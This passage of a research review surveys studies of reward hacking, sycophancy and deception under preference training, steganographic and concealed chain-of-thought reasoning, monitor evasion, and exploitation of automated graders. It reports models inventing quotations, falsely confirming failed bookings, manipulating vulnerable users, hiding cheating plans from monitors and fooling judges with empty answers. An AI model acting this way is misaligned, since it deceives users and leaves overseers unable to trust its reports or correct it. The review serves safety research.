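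Chandna and colleagues traced this to the inputs. The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, it answered no in roughly 86–88% of cases. For most questions, the model being trained could only guess and then argue for its guess. Its accuracy was about 52% before training and about 50% afterwards, which is what guessing between two answers would give.

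The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one or reward an answer for being correct. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never says this was part of the design. They think a company would treat both problems as major bugs.

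Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. These were too long for Llama-2, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the prompts to describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the passage. This time accuracy rose along with the reward model's score, from 49% before RLHF to 72% after it. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

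The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on programs, so their critique weakens this half of the study less.

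### The reply and the limits of the rerun

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, not bugs, because they wanted to study flawed supervision. A reward model without the passage was meant to simulate real raters who have too little time to check an answer against a long document. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They still considered the result unintended, because they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception.

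This reply is partly reasonable, since it is fairly common for a hurried rater not to have read the document, and nobody told the model to invent quotations. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to study behavior that arises "from standard, innocuous practices". It also does not explain why the model was not given the passage either. A developer who wanted correct answers would not normally withhold the text that contains them.

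The rerun also has weaknesses, since it covered only one of the three settings (the passages with the general reward model) and included no human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues explain that their academic budget was tight and that each run took about three days on eight specialized processors.

A control experiment conflicts with the researchers' own summary, in which they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the truncated passages and the reward model's lack of access to them. They restored both faults but kept the new model and the new prompts. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The newer model or the new prompts were apparently enough to remove it, though the researchers did not test which. They argue that the original finding looks fragile in either case.

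Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it requires the score to rise while accuracy falls. This excludes a model whose score rises while its accuracy stays near chance. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with people, whose approval rose while correctness hardly changed.

The corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody measured whether people could spot those errors, which is the main question about legibility.

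The critique weakens the claim about training more than the findings about people. The evaluators had the complete passages, but they still accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers from the RLHF-trained model in the comparison. This is good evidence that people under time pressure have trouble judging such arguments, however the model came to write them. Both sides agree that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how strong that incentive is when a model has a fair chance of being right. In the corrected run, the model could earn a higher score by answering correctly, so it had less to gain from persuasion.

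### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues criticized a claim about annotators, whom developers pay to rate outputs. They consider feedback from ordinary users a separate issue, and accept that it has already led to misleading behavior in deployed products. A user who clicks "thumbs up" often has less information than the model about what happened, and fixing the training code will not change that.

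In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it to write more replies like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down.

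In one setting, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to carry on as if it had never tried. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The false confirmation is a simple case of legibility gaming because it looks like the report of a completed task and the user can't check it at the time.

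In other settings, the model learned to flatter users and give harmful advice. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal if those users rewarded encouragement. The researchers then made only some users vulnerable in this way and included hints about each user's character in the conversation. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and treated everyone else properly. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

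The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's results on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no substantial change.

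No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The vulnerable users were also easier to identify than real people might be. The experiment shows that models trained this way can find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, but not how common these weaknesses are.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, provide a useful comparison with the experiment on passages, because their model had access to the facts. They tested models that an earlier study had tuned for user satisfaction, acting as assistants in a simulated shop. The user wants a certain feature, such as 5G support, and can see only the prices. The assistant's product information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or leaves it unspecified. For Llama-3-8b, the rates at which the assistant claimed that the product had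 the feature were:

| Assistant's information | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test. When the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, the information it had supported the claim about 73% of the time before tuning and only 39% afterwards.

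The middle row resembles the truncated passages because the assistant lacked the information and made a convenient claim anyway. In the bottom row, the assistant claimed in two thirds of cases that the feature was there, even though it had data showing that the feature was absent, so missing information cannot explain those claims.

To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each statement. They summarize the relationship between these probabilities and its claims in an index,

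1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the two. A value near 0 means that the claims closely follow the probabilities (or systematically reverse them), and a value near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. After tuning, the model's claims had come apart from its probabilities, which themselves had changed much less. Training seems to have affected what the model reported more than what it could work out.

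According to the paper, tuning also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. But another language model did most of the labeling, and human raters agreed only weakly with each other about which statements belonged in categories like this one. The false claims about products are easier to verify. The researchers did not test whether the claims fooled anyone.

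Something similar may have happened in a real product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing models around users' well-being, treats such withdrawals as evidence that optimizing for short-term approval fails predictably. The withdrawal shows that excessive flattery can get past a developer's pre-release checks. It is weaker evidence that optimizing for approval caused the flattery, because outsiders cannot rerun the training without that optimization.

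### How much preference training adds

Even if training on approval can make a model misleading, ordinary preference training may not be the main source of such behavior in released models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They compared three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) before and after preference training, which was possible because the developers had published a copy of each model after every stage of training.

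The researchers ran three tests on each model. One measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, another how often it adopted the user's opinions, and the third how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before preference training, the models had learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, and their scores at that point were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

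Before any instruction training, OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure 78.4% of the time, more often than at any later stage. Its tendency to adopt users' opinions rose only from 79.6% to 81.8% with preference training, but jumped to 93.5% in a final stage that rewarded answers that could be checked automatically. A reward that doesn't depend on approval evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stop agreeing with people.

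*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) includes a smaller test with a similar result. The test measured how often models pretended to comply with harmful requests while giving deliberately flawed answers. Across six public models, those with preference training did not do this significantly more often than those with only instruction training. With so few models, the test could have missed even a fairly large difference.

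These results count against the idea that preference training is the main cause of misleading behavior in every model. They are compatible with the user-feedback experiments because the developers of these open models trained them on ready-made comparisons. Williams and colleagues repeatedly collected new feedback on their model's latest replies, which gave it many more chances to learn what users would reward.

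Sycophancy is also only part of the problem. Anyone but the user would see through some sycophantic answers, and a model can write a convincing wrong answer even for a rater who has no opinion to flatter. To find out when models learn to write convincing wrong answers, researchers could repeat Wen and colleagues' human study on successive versions of an open model and measure how many wrong answers people accept after each training stage.

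## Hidden content in readable text

A readable text can contain a message that only some readers notice. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons gave the standard example in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters. If the prisoners share a code, they can hide the plan in a letter about family news, and the warden may understand every sentence without noticing it. This technique is called steganography, and it differs from encryption, which hides a message's content but not its existence.

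A writer can express the same thought in many ways, which leaves room to hide content in ordinary language. A reader who can follow a chain of thought doesn't know whether it also has a second meaning, or whether the model left out the consideration that decided the matter. Researchers call text "encoded reasoning" when it helps the model solve a problem in a way that outsiders cannot follow. Omission is a different failure because the text contains nothing to decode. Either can defeat a monitor, a person or model that reads chains of thought for signs of misbehavior.

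### The missing sample of innocent text

Classical definitions of steganography use a reference distribution, which describes the messages a sender with nothing to hide would produce and how often each would occur. Hidden content is secure if nobody can statistically distinguish the messages carrying it from messages in the reference distribution. With photographs, an inspector can collect many untouched ones and check whether a suspect file differs from them.

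Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this approach is circular for chains of thought, because researchers would already need to know which reasoning is innocent to collect a sample of it. A sample from another model is a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods.

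Many current tests ask a language model whether the text looks suspicious or illegible. These tests can flag strange text that has no hidden meaning, since quirks of training can produce it, and they can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, sometimes used odd words in its reasoning, and it remains unclear whether they meant anything. In the extreme case, coded messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, so no statistical test of the text alone can detect them, even with a perfect reference sample.

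### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues look at what readers can do with a text. The prisoners use a code because they want to escape, so the code should eventually affect what they do. An auditor who cannot read the code may still notice that a letter helps one reader much more than another.

This requires a notion of information that depends on the reader. A letter in French may contain plenty of information, but none of it is usable by someone who reads only English. For a given task and a given kind of reader, the usable information in a text is

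I = U(task and text) − U(task alone),

where U is the highest average score that this kind of reader can achieve. The auditor chooses the task and the scoring. The Receiver is a reader who knows the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. The steganographic gap is then

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel).

Dividing Δ by I(Receiver) gives the normalized gap, the share of the text's usable information that the Sentinel misses. When a model writes encoded reasoning for its own use, it is both the sender and the Receiver.

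Suppose the task is 100 yes-or-no questions, and each reader gets 50 right without any text. Three texts might have these effects:

| Text | Receiver's score with it | Sentinel's score with it | Gap | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written openly | 90 | 90 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 0 |
| Partly in code | 90 | 60 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 0.75 |
| No relevant content | 50 | 50 | 0 − 0 = 0 | undefined |

The last row matters for oversight because it shows that the measure detects coded content but not content the model leaves out. If a model works out its plan without writing it down, the text helps no reader, so the gap is zero.

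The two readers also need to be well matched in ability. Suppose a weaker Sentinel scores 30 without the openly written text and 80 with it. It gains 50 points while the Receiver gains 40, so the gap is −10, even though the Sentinel still gets fewer answers right than the Receiver. Anwar and colleagues observed negative gaps like this when they used a smaller model as the Sentinel. A Sentinel that cannot follow difficult but honest reasoning will produce a positive gap even when the text contains no code. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several Sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

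For some purposes, the cause of the gap may not matter. If the Sentinels are people, a positive gap means the text contains relevant information people can't use, whether or not it was put there deliberately. That is close to saying the text is not fully legible to them.

### Testing the measure on planted codes

Current models have only basic steganographic abilities, so Anwar and colleagues created codes of known strength and checked whether the gap increased with that strength. In the simplest test, they gave the Receiver the original reasoning and the Sentinel a version with some words scrambled. With the same model in both roles, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the share of scrambled words increased.

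They also trained three versions of a model to track a series of coin flips. The first reasoned in ordinary words, the second used a small private vocabulary, and the third used a larger one. Reading its own reasoning raised the third version's accuracy by 52 percentage points. Reading that same reasoning raised the second version's accuracy by 37 points, a normalized gap of 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. For the version that used only ordinary words, the gap was 0.92.

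When the text came from the model with the small vocabulary, the ordinary version had a gap of 0.70. The Sentinel was missing two code words both here and in the comparison that gave 0.29, so counting unfamiliar words would not have predicted how much a reader missed.

The size of the gap can depend on the task. In one experiment, the same partly scrambled text had almost no gap when the task was to predict the answer to a problem, but a large one when the task was to detect whether the model had written that somebody was evaluating it. An auditor who tested only for the answer would have cleared the text.

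Another experiment shows that a text with no gap can still hide something important. Anwar and colleagues used loan applications in which the correct decision, by design, depended on the applicant's nationality. They trained a model to summarize each application and then decide from the summary, penalizing it for mentioning nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, while a rule based only on finances would have reached about 70%, so the summaries must have carried more than the financial facts.

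But a copy of the model without this training could predict the decision from the summaries just as well (88% for both). Neither copy could work out the nationality. The researchers conclude that the summaries conveyed the decision openly, through their style, and were not steganographic under their definition. That seems right as a matter of definition, but a loan officer could still read such a summary and receive a discriminatory decision without being told the reason for it.

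The measure also has practical limits. Anwar and colleagues estimate each reader's best score by prompting a model, which may not bring out its full ability. Underestimating the Sentinel's score produces false alarms, and underestimating the Receiver's causes the measure to miss real codes. As in any behavioral test, a model that recognizes the test might also perform below its ability. The auditor needs correct answers to score the task, and the hidden content has to have an effect during the test, so the measure would miss a message that a model acts on much later.

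### What paraphrasing can and cannot remove

One defense is to have another model rewrite a text before anyone uses it. The rewrite should keep the meaning but destroy any code that depends on exact wording, without anyone having to find the code first.

Anthropic used this idea to test Claude Opus 4.6 for encoded reasoning. Researchers collect correct reasoning from a model after reinforcement learning and have another model paraphrase it. They then train one copy of the original base model on the unedited reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the second copy does worse, the first may have benefited from something in the original wording. If both do equally well, any code in that wording was presumably unimportant.

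The test relies on the paraphraser to remove codes and nothing else. To check this, Anwar and colleagues trained models to convey nationality in loan summaries in six different ways, with two codes each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. A decoder could read all six perfectly before paraphrasing. They tried a mild paraphraser, adapted from Anthropic's, and an aggressive one with instructions to disrupt every possible code. The decoder's accuracy afterwards was:

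| Location of the code | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the mild paraphraser fully removed one code out of six. The aggressive one did better on formatting and wording but also damaged the content. A language model that compared samples of the summaries before and after paraphrasing found lost or altered information in 16% of the aggressive paraphrases and 3% of the mild ones. In one case the paraphraser changed "annual" expenses to "monthly" without changing the figure, a twelvefold error.

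No paraphraser could have done well on the last row, because a faithful rewrite preserves the meaning and any message it carries. It also preserves a biased selection of facts, and it can't restore a reason that the model never wrote down.

Anthropic's test is therefore hard to interpret whatever the result. If performance stays the same after paraphrasing, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived. If performance drops, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues caution that they planted their codes by training on examples. Codes that develop on their own may be messier and easier to break, and a math solution leaves less room to hide a code than a loan summary does.

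Using their own measure, the researchers found a positive gap for all six codes, between 27 and 52 percentage points of accuracy. But the largest gap was partly due to the Sentinel's unfamiliarity with the style of those summaries. When they had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which would remove about a third of the gap.

Paraphrasing may work better for explaining a code than for destroying it. In the coin-flip task, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalizing it for changing the Receiver's answer. The model nearly eliminated the gap by making the information usable to the Sentinel. To train it, they needed a Receiver that knew the code and a task that revealed the code, and a developer who only suspects a code may have neither.

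### Penalizing bad reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested penalizing a model when its chain of thought reveals a plan to cheat. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks with automatic tests, and it learned to make the tests report success without solving the problem. It often stated this plan in its chain of thought. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

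The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With light training pressure, the models became more capable and cheated less. With more pressure, the model kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intention, so the monitor missed most of the cheating. A model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by changing what it wrote.

This is Goodhart's law applied to reasoning text. The result is evidence of concealment but not necessarily of steganography, because a model can hide an intention by leaving it out of the text.

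### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers usually respond by withholding the chain of thought from graders, the programs or models whose scores determine the reward in training. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, specify that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Monitors may still read the reasoning and raise an alarm.

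OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains why ungraded reasoning might stay candid. Training doesn't penalize the model for anything it writes there, and it favors whatever reasoning helps the model reach a good answer. But leaving the reasoning ungraded means developers give up an easy way to discourage the bad plans they see in it. They also have to be careful how they respond when a monitor flags a problem. If they keep adjusting the training and starting again until the monitor finds nothing, they are selecting by hand for reasoning that looks clean.

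Companies have found the rule difficult to follow. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of several released models during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three such incidents at Anthropic. The most recent exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

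OpenAI concluded that its own mistake had probably done little harm. The graders' scores did not noticeably depend on whether they saw the reasoning, and the models' scores on tests of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the mistake had raised about deploying these models.

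The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and the grader marked it down each time, only about 15 episodes in a million would be affected, too few for OpenAI's comparison of graders to detect. Because training runs are so large, those episodes might still be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal, without changing its reasoning in other situations. Redwood Research considered this kind of suppression unlikely and put its probability at around 3%.

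Even completely hiding the reasoning from the grader might not be enough, because pressure on final outputs can spread to the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) identifies two ways this can happen when the grader sees only the output. First, the same network writes both texts, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may also start to write innocent-looking reasoning. Second, the answer follows from the reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning may make an innocent-looking answer more likely, in which case training will reinforce both. The paper proposes a remedy for each mechanism and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training.

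Redwood Research thinks this spillover could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading. It thinks the same of training new models on text from older ones, which may pass on reasoning that is already hard to monitor. It therefore thinks that focusing too much on keeping graders away from chains of thought would be a mistake.

### From capability to deployment

There is strong evidence that language models can hide content in simple cases. In research that Anwar and colleagues review, models could pass hidden messages or reason in simple codes after suitable instructions or training, but they did worse on longer and more complex problems. As with the sneaky provers, we can learn little from these results about how often models would hide content unasked.

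There is less evidence that models learn to hide content in training when no one teaches them a code. Anwar and colleagues cite one experiment in which hidden communication emerged when models trained against an overseer. In another, a model penalized for using certain phrases learned to express the same content in other terms, and did so beyond the training examples. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025) designed the original loan task, in which their model first developed hints that any capable reader could use. After much more training, it switched to a private code that the untrained model could not use. Anwar and colleagues saw only the first stage in their version, so the switch may depend on the model and the length of training. These results show that concealment can emerge in artificial tasks that reward it, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it.

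There is no confirmed case in a deployed system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a well-designed code would look like ordinary reasoning, so the value of this report depends on how well OpenAI's tests could detect one.

The same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. When the researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and in OpenAI's broader evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

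Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking on controllability, which OpenAI measures by asking a model to follow an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* in the Financial Express. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported low scores on this measure.

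Controllability is only an indirect sign of risk. Inc. Russia reports that in a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, those with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. The study attributed the decline in transparency partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A model's reasoning can therefore become less informative even if nothing in training rewards concealment.

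Astra does not appear to use steganography, so OpenAI infers that its ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model that cannot hide its reasoning in the text has to plan any misbehavior without writing the plan down, and hard tasks have usually required written steps. This protection weakens as models become able to do more without those steps. In the study Inc. Russia describes, newer models were increasingly able to solve complex problems without a detailed written record.

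## Automated checkers and questions without an answer key

Training a language model requires scoring far more answers than people could check. Even in a small experiment, a model can write 76,800 answers in one run. Programs and other models therefore do most of the checking. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. A program may compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. It may inspect an environment, such as a set of files, to see whether an agent left it in the right state. Where neither is possible, as in much medical advice, a language model usually grades the output against written criteria. Li and colleagues stress that correctness in training data is always relative to a particular checker. A model in training can game a checker by finding outputs that it wrongly accepts.

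### Which errors training exploits

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of these errors. Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong answer earns a, so the advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − a − b.

If the errors are random, training still pushes the model toward correct answers as long as J is positive, but more slowly. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which leaves J at 0.2. One model's score on a math benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the verdicts were right. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

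Checker errors that depend on a feature of the output are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that feature. In another study, a checker for an arithmetic task accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

The model also has to come across the flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the required box around the result. A model already inclined to write such answers began exploiting the judge after about 300 of them had earned a reward. A model without that inclination wrote only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. A false positive rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to what training will do, since a rare flaw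 can come to dominate the model's behavior and a common one may do little harm.

### Rules that reject and judges that accept

Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. Such a program may not recognize "180 minutes" as the same answer as "3 hours". The share of correct answers rejected grew as the models writing the answers became more capable.

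Huang and colleagues then had a small language model act as a judge and reconsider every answer that the rules rejected. This raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. Next they fine-tuned the judge. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model in training learned to fool it. Judges that gave only a verdict, without writing out their reasoning first, were harder to fool.

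In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed the weakness when one of their training runs collapsed into very short answers with no content, which the judge kept accepting. They tried ten such answers on a range of judges, all of which were given the correct answer. On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%.

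Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had accepted 9.0% of empty answers. Fine-tuning it on 160,000 ordinary graded answers brought this rate close to zero, but on a second set of questions it still accepted one kind of empty answer 11.5% of the time. Adding 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong to the training data reduced that figure to 0.1%, and the repaired judge agreed with human graders as well as before.

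Zhao and colleagues tested the repair only on fixed answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair tested in training, where it cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses seen without it. But a new search found other empty answers that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so retraining a judge on known tricks evidently leaves it vulnerable to others.

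No human reader would mistake an empty answer for a solution, but automated judges also make errors that people might share. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), models that review code give too much weight to clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little to defects that appear only when the program runs. If the judge has to give a score before its reasons, it tends to make up reasons to fit that score.

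*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that models in training pick up a judge's systematic wrong rejections. If several judges doubt the same kind of correct answer, the model learns to refuse questions that call for that kind of answer, and using a jury of judges does not prevent this.

### VerifierBench

A model can write a program to check outputs instead of judging each one itself. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on this. Each model received the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, such as fixing a bug or handling a bank customer's request, and had to write a checker for each one. The researchers ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, which included unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

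All the models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. Yin and colleagues score them by adding the two percentages and subtracting 100, which gives J as a percentage:

| Checkers written by | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
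|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 |
| (a program that rejects everything) | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Testing these checkers only with bad solutions would rank Doubao's above Astra's and the useless program above both. No attempt to cheat can get past the useless program either. GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers came close to this on tasks where the checker inspects an agent's actions or their results, accepting none of the attempts to cheat but only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

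A checker that rejects everything is also useless for training. Common training methods compare several answers to the same problem and reinforce the better ones, so if the checker rejects them all, the model learns nothing from that problem. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, 88–96% of each model's wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task.

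For example, one of Astra's checkers for a bank's customer-service task listed the tools an agent could use but left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup. Astra had tested the checker on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the lookup, and the test never passed anyway. In other cases the test did pass, because the model tried only solutions that shared its mistaken assumption. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so we cannot tell how common each cause is.

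Checkers written by people often make the opposite error and accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, in which an attacker found a wrong solution that passed the official tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Yin and colleagues had to discard 45 of their original 267 tasks because the existing checkers were faulty, and most of those checkers counted skipped tests as passes.

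### Judging without a key

A judge with no answer key has to decide from the output alone. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer grade-school math problems, judge its own answers and train on its own verdicts. Zhou measured accuracy with an answer key that neither the model nor the judge could see. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. A control run that used the same method but rewarded answers for matching the key showed no such inflation.

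Accuracy was this low because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. If A is the model's accuracy, and a and b are the judge's error rates as before, then the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − A)·a − A·b.

The gap between a model's apparent and actual accuracy can never exceed 1 − A, where A is its actual accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time can appear up to 80 points better than it is, while one that is right 90% of the time can appear only 10 points better. When Zhou allowed the model to reason, its accuracy was 84% before this training and the gap afterwards was about 9 points. Questions at the edge of a model's ability are the ones exposed to this problem, and they are also where a user most needs a reliable verdict.

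Other judges didn't solve the problem. A judge from the same family, with more than three times as many parameters, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Even when Zhou required three judges from different families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Instructing the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped either, as it still accepted 72% of them.

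What did help was making the judge write down its own answer before it compared it with the model's. It then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. As long as the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If it solves a share s of the problems on which the model is wrong, then

a ≤ 1 − s.

Having a judge answer the question first works best when the judge can do the task itself. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate could not exceed 7%. A judge that could solve only 20% would reject about 80% of the correct answers, because its own answers would not match them. In a programming experiment, answering first made the weakest judge slightly worse, since most of its own programs were wrong.

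### Does legibility carry over to unsolved problems?

Training for legibility has a similar limitation, because the rewards in prover-verifier games depend on an answer key. A developer can train on solved problems and use the model on unsolved ones, but what the prover and verifier learned may not carry over.

There are good reasons to think that some of what models and checkers learn from questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them. A dropped condition or an unsupported step is the same kind of error whether or not anyone knows the answer, and a model that has learned to show each step may do so on any problem. Checkers can also generalize. Zhao and colleagues' repaired judges rejected kinds of empty answers that were absent from their training data, including on other sets of questions.

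On the other hand, unsolved problems are usually harder, and a checker's record on easy problems may be a poor guide to its performance on hard ones. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a checker without a key rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A harder problem may also need a kind of argument that was absent from the checker's training, in which case the sneaky prover's earlier attempts would include no similar wrong solutions.

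If training stops when problems no longer have an answer key, the model applies the habits it has already learned to the new problems. If training continues with the checker's verdicts as the reward, the model is again under pressure to exploit the checker, and there is no key to reveal the exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the model's most common answer to each problem served as the key. Within about 260 steps, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48%, while the reward kept rising.

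Correct answers for a limited set of problems may be enough to prevent a collapse. In another cited study, obtaining them for 20% of the problems worked when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

Researchers could test the bet directly by training a prover and verifier on easy problems and then asking people to judge solutions to much harder ones. They would need answers to the hard problems but would use them only to count the judges' mistakes, as Zhou did with the hidden key. A good result would justify some confidence, although the test could only use problems that somebody had already solved.

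### What takes the place of the key

Some methods also train the checker, or use fewer known answers. Li and colleagues observe that when models generate their own training data, people still have to choose an "anchor" that determines which outputs count as good, such as an answer key, a program or a majority vote. The methods differ mainly in which anchor they use.

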